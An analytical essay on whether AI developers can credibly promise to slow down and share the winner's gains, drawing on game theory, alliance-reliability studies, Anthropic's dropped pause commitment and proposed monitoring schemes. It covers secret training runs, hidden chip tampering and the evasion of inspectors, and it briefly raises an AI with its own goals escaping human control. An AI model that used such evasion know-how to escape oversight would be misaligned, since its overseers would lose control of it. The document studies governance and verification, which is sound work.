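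The loss of 0.146 depends on the assumption that successors who keep everything will use it as Alice would wish. New owners, a government or an AI with its own goals may not. If Alice values their keeping everything at only 0.6, then binding them to the agreement, including to using her half as she wants, raises her payoff from winning from 0.6 to 0.707, even if Bob's side never shares. She therefore has more reason to bind her successors when she trusts them less to serve her aims.

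### Changing the decision or adding value

Improving compliance can raise Alice's payoff even if she would slow anyway. If she would otherwise race, it may not help her until compliance is likely enough to make her slow. Suppose Bob is certain to slow and a lone racer again wins 80 per cent of the time. If σ is 0.6, Alice slows whatever the value of *c*, and every 10 points of *c* add about 0.02 to her payoff. If σ is 0.9, she races at every value of *c* and gains nothing from an increase.

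At a σ of 0.8, raising *c* from 0.3 to 0.5 gains the developer nothing, because she races at both levels. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 changes her decision and increases her payoff from 0.64 to 0.666. Going from 0.8 to 1 adds another 0.041 without changing her decision. She might therefore refuse to make the effort to raise *c* from 0.3 to 0.5, since it is useful only if somebody else then raises it further.

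Nobody knows σ, and published assumptions cover almost every case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* bases its 15 per cent risk of catastrophe partly on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of disasters such as a permanent loss of human control. That risk makes σ 0.85 and the required *c* 0.87. At Aarne and Petrie's minimum risk of 10 per cent, σ is 0.9 and no *c* is enough. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* uses scenarios, not meant as estimates, with a 25 or 75 per cent risk at full speed. If a lone racer were that dangerous, the required *c* would be 0.48 at 25 per cent, and Alice would slow without any sharing at 75 per cent.

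If Alice has to decide before she learns more, only her average estimate of σ matters, because her payoffs change in proportion to σ. She would make the same decision if σ were equally likely to be 0.6 or 1 as she would if she knew it was 0.8, so uncertainty about σ is not in itself a reason to slow down.

A higher chance of compliance matters more if Alice can learn about the danger before deciding. Suppose σ is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9. If she must decide today, she has to use the average, 0.75, and slowing down requires a *c* of about 0.48, so raising *c* from 0.2 to 0.4 is worth nothing to her. If she will learn σ first, the same increase is worth about 0.02, because there is an even chance that she will slow down and benefit from the more reliable promise. It can therefore be worth starting work on compliance while Alice still expects to race.

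Outsiders such as a government may not know what Alice believes. Suppose they think her estimate of σ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9. Each 10-point rise in *c* then has about a 9 per cent chance of changing her decision. If *c* is 0.5, cutting the lone racer's chance of winning from 80 to 70 per cent has about a 36 per cent chance of changing it. On these assumptions, that cut is about as likely to change her decision as raising *c* by 40 points.

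Another reason the thresholds are sharp is that Alice has only two options. A developer that can choose how careful to be, like the teams in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, may respond to small improvements in *c*. Bova and colleagues, who added a pledge to that model, say the largest concern for the pledge's credibility is doubt about whether other firms will honour it.

The effect of such doubts can be calculated for two teams that don't know anybody's capability and regard a rival's victory as being as bad as a disaster. As before, the largest possible capability is 1 and value is linear. Suppose the winner promises half of the outcome to the loser, no matter how careful either has been:

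| Chance that the winner shares | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 42% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 67% or more | 0% |

In this model, a promise to share makes the race safer even if the winner will probably break it. Once the chance of sharing reaches two thirds, making the promise more reliable does not reduce the risk any further.

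## How often have comparable promises been kept?

The calculations so far take as given the chance that a promise will hold. The obvious way for Alice to estimate that chance is to look at what people have done when an old promise became burdensome to keep. Nobody has yet won a race like hers, so every comparison is loose. Military alliances are among the better comparisons, because a government promises years in advance to make sacrifices, and no court can compel it to make them when the time comes.

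### Allies in wartime

Political scientists' estimates of how often states keep their alliance commitments range from about a quarter to about three quarters of the time. Storm reviews the studies in *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), written for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The earliest, from the 1980s, checked whether states joined their allies' wars. But many treaties apply only in specific circumstances, such as an attack by a particular enemy, and some promise no more than neutrality or consultation. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) reconsidered the earlier results by comparing what each state did with what its treaty required, and found a much higher rate. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds again found that states kept about 75 per cent of their commitments.

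Storm reports that Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used the same approach, extended the period to 2003, and found a lower figure. The newest estimate comes from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (2025).

| Estimate | Period | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies from the 1980s | Up to 1965 | 23% and 27% |
| Leeds, Long and Mitchell | 1816 to 1945 | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, all alliances | 1816 to 2003 | 50% |
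| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, defence pacts only | 1816 to 2003 | 41% |
| Chiba, Johnson and Leeds | Two centuries | About 67% |

Later estimates are lower because they include the years after 1945. Chiba and his co-authors attribute the lower figure for alliances of several states in that period to a few closely related cases. But estimates differ even for the years before the Second World War. The Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker* cites a study that puts the pre-war rate at 66 per cent.

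It can be hard to tell whether a state broke a promise. The United States once signed a treaty promising to defend its allies in South-East Asia, but only against communist aggression. So when India and Pakistan went to war in 1971, the treaty did not oblige the United States to help Pakistan, although Storm notes that a separate 1959 agreement did. Similarly, if Alice won and kept everything, she could argue that Bob had not met the conditions for a share.

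All these figures come from alliances that faced a war. An aggressor will prefer to attack states whose allies it expects to stay out of the war, and the figures leave out promises that deterred an attack. Storm therefore suspects that alliances are more reliable than the figures imply. The studies also count a promise as kept only if the ally goes to war. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not honoured any alliance commitment since 1945, yet most of its alliances have lasted.

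This is mildly encouraging for Alice. The sharing promise falls due whenever somebody wins, not when an aggressor chooses to test it, so the reliability of all alliances would be a better guide than the reliability of those an enemy thought were weak. However, a state that abandons an ally still has neighbours and trading partners and will probably need allies again, while a winner with a decisive advantage will not need them.

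### When power or leaders change

*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) studies how alliances end, whether or not a war tests them. Of 304 two-country alliances signed between 1816 and 1989, 34 per cent ended in a violation, 25 per cent because the members renegotiated their obligations, 16 per cent because they had served their purpose, and 11 per cent when an outside power conquered a member.

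Members were more likely to end an alliance early if their power had changed a great deal since they signed. Leeds and Savun expected this whether a member had grown stronger or weaker, because a stronger state can look after itself and a weaker one is less useful to its partner. Changes in a member's internal politics, a smaller outside threat and new alliances with other states also made an early end more likely. After winning the race, Alice would be much stronger, would no longer face a threat from Bob and might answer to new people, so three of these four conditions could apply at once.

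The evidence on successors is more mixed. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) examines what happened to two-country alliances between 1919 and 2001 when a new leader depended on different groups in society from the last one. Such changes made non-democracies more likely to abandon an alliance before its scheduled end, but had no effect on that likelihood in democracies.

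*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) found a similar pattern in United Nations votes and economic sanctions. In trade, however, new leaders with different supporters were more likely to change policy in democracies too. Nieman and Gibler doubt that democracies are more reliable allies. After accounting for how dangerous a country's surroundings are, they find that democracies keep their commitments about as often as other states, and that allies in riskier environments are more likely to abandon each other.

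A company is not a democracy, so if new owners with different interests replace Alice, the closest comparison is the case in which successors did abandon alliances. The finding about democracies may not apply even if a democratic government seized the company, because it comes from alliances that the new government could still use, and Bob would have nothing left to offer.

### Arms agreements and later governments

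The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a kind of promise to slow down. The United States and the Soviet Union each agreed not to build a nationwide defence against missiles, because a side that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Richard Nixon signed the treaty, and the next five presidents kept it. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew the United States in June 2002.

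The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed either side to withdraw if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests, so Bush did not violate it by leaving. He argued that the threat now came from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Russia was also much weaker than the Soviet Union had been in 1972. A sharing promise with a similar exit clause would be worth very little, because the winner could cite its own victory as the extraordinary event.

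The Soviet Union broke the same treaty earlier by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk. American satellites spotted it in 1983, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle it. The Biological Weapons Convention, also signed in 1972, worked much less well. It had no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years afterwards. Western governments learned its scale only when scientists defected. Bob's secret training run could resemble either case, depending on whether anyone outside his company can detect it.

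Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The next American president, Donald Trump, withdrew from the deal in May 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. About a year later, Iran began to exceed them. Iran could respond because it still had its scientists and centrifuges, whereas a developer facing a rival with a decisive advantage could not respond effectively.

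Some agreements have outlasted dozens of governments. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which bans military activity on the continent and freezes territorial claims, survived the Cold War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. But no country could have dominated the others by seizing Antarctica. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a harder test, because nuclear weapons are valuable to the states that give them up. Most of those states have kept their promise, though North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

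These are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so they can't show how often such promises are kept. They suggest that an arms agreement can last for decades while each party can respond to a breach. None of them shows whether a government keeps a promise to a rival that has become powerless.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-documented case from the AI industry is Anthropic's promise, in its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause if its safety work fell behind. The policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company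 to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" then.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the commitment, 29 months after Anthropic made it. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said it was reinforcing what had worked and improving the rest. The company told Business Insider that the reasons for the change were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

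The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them. Anthropic had issued four further versions of the policy by 8 July.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change from inside Anthropic, addresses whether the company broke its promise. He points out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But he accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and he holds the company responsible for that.

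One commenter on another copy of the post looked at an earlier explanation of such commitments, which said that developers would delay their work "if needed" to get safeguards ready in time. The explanation did not explicitly promise a unilateral pause, but the commenter thought it would be odd if the delay had depended on an unstated condition that everyone else delay too.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every laboratory's safety promises worthless. He asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, said that the change confirmed his view that the policy was empty. A reader of a copy of the same article asked where Yudkowsky had predicted this, since he would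 deserve credit only if he had said so in advance.

Whether or not "broken" is a fair word, Bob can learn from this that competitive pressure was enough to change Anthropic's policy in less than two and a half years. The company had kept the right to make that change. It had the same chief executive throughout, and it had not been taken over or won anything.

But no rival had agreed to slow down in return for Anthropic's promise to pause, and Anthropic gave its rivals' speed as a main reason for dropping the promise. The episode is therefore strong evidence against relying on a unilateral promise to slow down, but much weaker evidence about what Anthropic would do if its rivals were slowing down too. It is even weaker evidence about whether Anthropic would keep a promise to share. By the time that promise falls due, the competition that pushed Anthropic to change its mind will be over, but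 Anthropic will also no longer need to keep a rival's goodwill.

### Promises without a test

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

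OpenAI appears never to have invoked the clause. It has not necessarily broken its word, because it decides which rivals are safety-conscious and how close they are. When several companies are within a few months of each other, each can also reasonably expect to be first. Alice could not rely on such a clause unless someone other than Bob decided when it applied.

OpenAI's former limit on profits is closer to a sharing promise, though it benefited a charity rather than a rival. In 2019, the company capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. In a 2025 restructuring, the parties replaced the cap with an ownership stake of roughly a quarter for the non-profit, before the company had made the enormous profits that the cap was meant to divide. Whether that was a good exchange depends on how large the profits turn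 out to be.

The endorsements of September 2026 are hard to score for a different reason. Berkowitz noted at the time that it was not yet clear whether the companies agreed on what "slow" meant. According to Huamani and Chan, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it otherwise could be. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI has slowed because they cannot observe how fast it would otherwise have gone.

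The pledge on outside evaluators was more definite. Anthropic committed, without waiting for its rivals, to give independent evaluators offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Outsiders could at least check whether the evaluators had arrived. Huamani and Chan quote Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, who said that this remains a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" step until companies settle and publish the details. A company could also keep this pledge in full without slowing down.

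David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season trick. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November is the closest thing to a response, but outsiders could not verify it.

In 2026, companies also paused work on their own after incidents involving their systems. A developer that stops because its safeguards have failed is protecting itself, and would have reason to stop even if it had promised nothing and had no rivals. These pauses show that developers sometimes find slowing worthwhile without a bargain, but not how they would treat a promise once keeping it only hurt them.

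### Promises in the laboratory

Researchers can measure how often people resist a temptation by repeating it many times in an experiment with real money. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg paired strangers and let the first player end the game, leaving both with $5, or trust the second player. A trusted second player could take $14 and leave the first with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gave the first player $12 five times out of six and nothing otherwise.

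The die let second players cheat undetected, since a first player who got nothing might just have been unlucky. Without communication, 44 per cent of second players chose to roll. When second players could first send a written message, 67 per cent did, and the share of first players who trusted them rose from 56 to 74 per cent. This is some evidence that a promise to share can affect behaviour even when it isn't binding.

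Rolling cost the second player $4 and gave the first player $10 on average. An equal split between Alice and Bob has almost the same ratio of loss to gain if both value a share at its square root, because the winner gives up 0.293 and the loser gains 0.707. But the stakes are very different, and someone who would give up $4 to keep a promise might not give up half of everything. The second players also chose before they knew whether their partners had trusted them, while the winner of a race would already have the prize when deciding whether to share it.

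Oliver Hauser and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), studied a situation more like the one a winner's successors would face. Each group of five players received a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Later groups could neither reward nor punish earlier ones.

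When the players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. A minority who took far more than their sustainable share did most of the damage. If four players take 10 each, a fifth who takes 20 exhausts the pool. If 80 per cent of people would take 10 and the rest would take 20, the chance that a group of five contains nobody who would take 20 is only 33 per cent.

The groups did much better when they voted and every player received the median proposed amount, because two greedy players could no longer outweigh three restrained ones. But voting protected the pool only if the result bound everyone.

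This experiment does not measure promise-keeping, because its players had made no promises and were not dealing with former rivals. It still matters to Alice because several people may be able to undo her promise after she wins, including a new chief executive, a major shareholder and a government minister. If each of them can do it alone, she needs all of them to be willing to share, so it is not enough that the typical person would be.

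### Can Alice get a number from this?

None of this evidence supports a particular value of *p*, the chance that Bob's successors will share. The alliance studies come closest, but their estimates differ by enough to change Alice's decision. Suppose σ is 0.8, racers get no share and both sides are equally reliable. As calculated earlier, she should slow only if *p* is above about 0.68. She would slow if she used the estimate of 74.5 per cent from Leeds and her co-authors, but would narrowly prefer to race if she used the newest estimate, about two thirds. The estimates differ because the researchers counted different wars and treaties, which has nothing to do with AI developers.

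The record is more useful for *q*, the chance that Bob keeps the slowdown promise. As long as the race is undecided, Alice and Bob can each still respond to what the other does, much as allies or nuclear powers can. One reason to set *q* below the historical rates is that Bob may be able to hide a training run, while an ally can't hide its failure to join a war.

The most important differences also lower *p*. Nearly everyone who broke or withdrew a promise in these cases still faced people who could retaliate or refuse to deal with them again. Even with that restraint, governments failed their allies in a quarter to a half of the cases in the better studies. A winner with a decisive advantage would not be restrained in this way and would have far more to gain by keeping everything.

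However, wartime figures probably understate how reliable alliances are, and a modest share may be much easier to give than military help. A government that honours an alliance may lose thousands of its own people, while a winner who controlled most of the world's resources would barely notice losing 1 per cent of them.

Alice could still start from the historical rates and adjust for what she knows. Suppose she thinks there is a two-thirds chance that Bob would share if he stayed in charge, but an even chance that he will lose control to people who would share nothing. Then *p* is one third. If she judges her own side equally reliable, this is just enough for her to slow down when σ is 0.7, where she needs about 0.29, but far too little when σ is 0.8. If she had started from Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's 50 per cent, *p* would be 0.25 and she would race in both cases.

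## What can raise the chance of compliance, and at what cost?

Alice and Bob can raise the chance of compliance by paying for inspections, rewarding restraint in advance or limiting what their successors can do, though each of these has a cost. For the slowdown promise, Gan works out when monitoring becomes too costly for a pause between two countries to last.

### How much time is there to answer a breach?

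In Gan's main example, one country leads the other by six months. The follower advances by doing its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which Gan calls diffusion.

Suppose the leader stops when the gap is 1, and each month the follower closes 0.05 through its own research and a tenth of the remaining gap through diffusion. The follower then needs about 11 months to catch up. At its initial speed of 0.15 a month it would need less than seven, but it slows down because it has less left to copy as the gap shrinks. In general it needs ln(1 + *fG*/*a*)/*f* months, where *G* is the gap, *a* is the monthly progress from its own research and *f* is the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. In the main example, which also lets research speed up over time, diffusion accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress, and the follower needs 12 months to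 catch a leader that has stopped.

Suppose both countries pause. The gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. A country that cheats later in the pause therefore has more computing power to cheat with. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it catches the leader after 12 months. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it restarts after two years, it needs 5.74 months.

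This is the leader's *response window*, the time it has to discover the breach and restart before the follower overtakes it. If restarting takes a month or two, the leader has that much less time to discover the breach. Inspectors who need up to ten months to find a breach would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

### When does deterrence cost too much?

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats successfully, it gets 3.2 and the country still pausing gets 0.6. If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the other country restarts because racing raises its payoff from 0.6 to 1, and the cheater also gets 1 instead of 3.2.

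Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of timely discovery reaches about 32 per cent, because its expected payoff is then roughly 2.5 (0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2). But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Monitoring at this level therefore discourages a government that shares Gan's payoffs but protects much less against a reckless one.

Inspections cost more when they have less time to achieve the same chance of discovering a breach. With a 12-month window, they must be able to uncover a continuing breach in 31 months on average. With a 5.74-month window, the average has to fall to 15 months. In Gan's example, this raises the cost to each country from 0.86 at the start of the pause to 1.80 in month 24. Each country gains only 1.5 by cooperating instead of racing, so in month 24 inspections could still deter a breach but would cost each country more than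 it gains. The cost equals the gain 18.9 months into the pause, when the window is 6.89 months.

The next table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
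| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The 31.8 in the table is the end of the model's range. The pause lasts 36 months, and after month 31.8 a cheater no longer has enough time to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule.

Safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, so each country will give up more to protect it. The follower has to match the leader's effort and let inspectors verify this. In Gan's simulations, this research cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by 32 per cent. Gan applies that percentage to an assumed risk of 10 per cent in the game, so the extra 6.6 months are an illustration, not a forecast.

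In the model, the window keeps shrinking as long as computing power grows, and a pause can hold only while deterrence costs no more than either country gains. The dates depend on the payoffs, the price of monitoring and a fixed 12-month period for catching a leader that cheats, all of which Gan chose. The follower's 12-month catch-up time comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

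Gan also assumes, more questionably, that the leader loses its position once the follower passes it. In Gan's simulation, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first. Gan therefore has to assume that a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a country can use it before the race ends.

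The result also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The game assumes a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race. The AI Futures Project's scenario implies 80 per cent, and at that risk a leader that catches the follower cheating would rather stay paused than restart. Its threat to restart is then empty, as in Chicken, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Six months of safety research lowers the risk enough to make the threat credible, but by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. If the risk is much lower than 40 per cent, cooperation is worth so little that the pause can hold for only the first few days.

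The last row of the table matters most for Alice and Bob. If two American companies are a few months apart and have similar numbers of chips, a company that cheats can catch up quickly. They could not begin a pause at Gan's baseline price for monitoring, but they could at half that price. Companies in one country might get monitoring more cheaply than hostile governments would, but nobody has measured the price for either.

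### What would inspectors watch?

The evidence inspectors need depends on what the parties promise. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei ranks possible agreements between states by difficulty. The easiest is a ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Tests before release are harder, followed by a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The hardest is a limit on the overall pace of AI development.

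*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) gives a detailed plan for a strict limit on AI training, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit.

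Inspectors can't count calculations unless they know where the chips are. The plan therefore requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) to be kept at monitored sites. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and spies, and would track new ones from the factory. At the monitored sites, inspectors would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

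Monitoring chips is not enough, because better algorithms let developers do more with fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given capability falls by two thirds each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to shrink to one chip within about two and a half years to give the same assurance. They therefore also want to ban some AI research and to check on researchers through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

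The plan leaves existing chips in use, which shortens the time a country would need to break out. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. A milder measure would freeze the stock of chips during a pause. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only because computing power grows, so a freeze would keep it from shrinking. These limits would also restrict everyone who wanted chips for harmless work.

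Hardware could do some of the inspectors' work. Aarne and Petrie describe AI chips with an extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case, which could report how the chip had been used or prevent certain uses. But if an American company designs that processor, China will worry about a hidden back door. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting two processors, one from each side, and shutting the chip down if their outputs disagree. Alternatively, each side could build the protective cases for the other's chips, which would give both sides a strong incentive to make the cases hard to break into.

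Factories would also need monitoring. Aarne and Petrie propose examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices into production, these checks would have about a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. With 100 doctored devices, the chance would be under 10 per cent. Random checks are therefore better at preventing a large secret training run, which needs many chips, than at preventing someone from copying a powerful model out of a secure site, which may take only one doctored device.

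Inspections can also create new dangers. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector's list of data centres could be used to choose targets for an attack, and inspectors who examine a training run may learn how to copy it. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan risks leaking sensitive information.

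Gan's monitoring cost counts only resources, not the harm to a country when inspections expose its work. If that harm were as large as the monitoring cost for each country, the total would double, and the two countries in Gan's example would never agree to a pause. This makes chips that confirm compliance without revealing the work they do attractive, though Aarne and Petrie expect today's commercial security designs to fall short of what governments would need.

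### Paying a rival in technology

Alice can also make the slowdown more attractive to Bob by paying him for it. If she is ahead, cash would be the simplest way, but *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft on races between states, shows why it may fail. A single large payment gives Bob no reason to stay out of the race once he has it. If Alice pays in instalments, her lead grows while Bob stays out, until he is so far behind that she no longer needs to pay him. Bob foresees this and plans to start racing just before she stops paying. Alice foresees that and stops paying earlier, and so on back to the first payment.

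In Stafford and Trager's pact, Bob does no research of his own, and in return Alice shares her knowledge. Each time she makes a discovery, she gives him an older one, so the gap between them never changes. If she stops sharing, Bob is still close enough to race, so his threat to do so remains as strong as it was at the start. He also avoids repeating her accidents, because she gives him only technology she has already tested.

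The pact can depend on how far the laggard is behind the leader. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, each side's knowledge comes in units, and the two cooperate only if the laggard is exactly two units behind. With a gap of one, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up, and with a gap of three or more, the leader isn't worried enough to share its knowledge. Higher stakes can help cooperation, since the leader in this example refuses to share at any gap when losing the race is made less bad.

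The bargain can hold without perfect information. Bob may decide that secret research isn't worthwhile if the final breakthrough is probably far away or accidents would do serious harm. If he can't see Alice's discoveries, she can hand over one unit on each of several fixed dates. Bad luck may still end that arrangement, because Bob can't tell whether Alice has nothing new to share or is cheating.

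Stafford and Trager compare their pact to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The first American and Soviet draft only banned the spread of nuclear weapons. States that were close to building their own objected, and the final text promised them help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. It is uncertain how much of this restraint the civilian help explains. Some research finds that countries receiving it were more likely to seek weapons, and one historian denies that the United States saw the treaty as a trade.

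Bob receives technology from Alice in return for stopping his research, but Alice continues hers and slows down only if she chooses to. The pact ends when she makes the final breakthrough, which she keeps. Even if her successors give Bob nothing more, he still has the technology he already received.

### Agreements between companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who could help companies prove restraint to each other. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, Amodei's plan would give these evaluators access to internal systems, training processes and safety practices. Inspectors who only counted chips would miss much of this, including what an unreleased model can do. But the evaluators would have to report quickly, given Fudenberg and Koh's result on delays.

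Evaluators would also have to report to someone outside the company. An evaluator who finds that Bob has sped up doesn't help Alice if only Bob's managers read the report. Critics quoted by Huamani and Chan ask how independent the evaluators can be and who will write their standards. Bob could withdraw the evaluators' access at any time, though if he did so publicly, Alice would at least know that something had changed.

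The law may be a bigger obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids rivals to agree to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that courts could treat a slowdown pact as an agreement to restrict output or hold back innovation, and that existing exemptions for joint research would protect it only partly. A company can normally slow down on its own without breaking this law, but it runs a legal risk if it makes its promise conditional on a rival's, and that condition is what makes the bargain attractive.

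Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow AI. Stan says the consumers built their case from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's view that coordinating on pace would need a waiver from competition law and Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for one. The alleged victims are paying subscribers, according to ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation is unproven, but it gives every company a reason to say less in public about what it will do if others slow down.

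Former officials of the Justice Department's antitrust division disagree about how the law treats agreements to slow AI development. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence believes agreements to prevent a catastrophe eventually increase output and are lawful. Roger Alford warns that the wrong kind of pact could amount to rivals agreeing not to improve their products. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for a similar agreement. They had worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

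American regulators see little need for an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would shield the leading companies from new competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites an official statement from 2014 that reassured companies about sharing technical information on cyberattacks. Evaluators could probably share warnings about dangerous behaviour on similar terms. But the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases, which is what the slowdown promise concerns.

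Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a planned agreement before signing it. Until a company gets a clear answer, Alice and Bob may avoid writing down precise terms, and vague terms are harder to monitor. A court would also refuse to enforce a pact that it found illegal. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a question for contributors about whether a joint slowdown needs special protection.

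### Binding the winner

Inspectors can do much less to make the winner keep its promise to share, since the loser may be unable to respond if the winner breaks it. The parties need something that already binds the winner's successors when the promise comes due.

| Device | Successors it can bind | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| **Charter or trust** | New managers and most new owners | A large enough majority of shareholders, or a government |
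| **Profit-sharing contract** | New managers and owners | A government, or a winner too strong for the courts |
| **Cross-shareholding** | New managers and owners | A winner that moves its assets elsewhere, or a government |
| **Government guarantee** | The company, whoever runs it | A later government |
| **AI enforcer** | Any person, company or government | Anyone able to alter the AI, or the AI itself |
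| **Growth in balanced steps** | Whoever is in charge on either side | A side that gains a decisive advantage in secret |

The first three depend on courts, so none of them would hold back an AI with its own goals that no longer needed people.

A charter can state that the company owes its rival a share, and a trust can give people with no financial stake the power to appoint directors who will honour that commitment. Anthropic has such a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but as the company described it in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders can change it without the trustees' consent. Legal authority may also not be enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Trustees who tried to give a rival half of what the company had won would probably meet more resistance.

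A profit-sharing contract gives the loser its own claim on the winner's profits. The windfall clause described earlier pays good causes, so Alice and Bob would have to name each other as recipients instead. They could not set the money aside in advance, because it doesn't exist yet. Forethought notes that courts in most common-law countries generally won't recognise the transfer of income from a contract that hasn't been signed. Alice's successors could also keep profits low on paper while using the technology to gain power, which the contract wouldn't cover.

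Such a pledge could make the race worse if it were badly drafted. Suppose Alice owns 1 per cent of her company, and the company pledges half of its winnings to causes that she will choose. If the company won, she would control just over half of the winnings instead of 1 per cent, so she would have far more reason to race. Independent trustees or a contract that paid the rival directly would remove much of this temptation.

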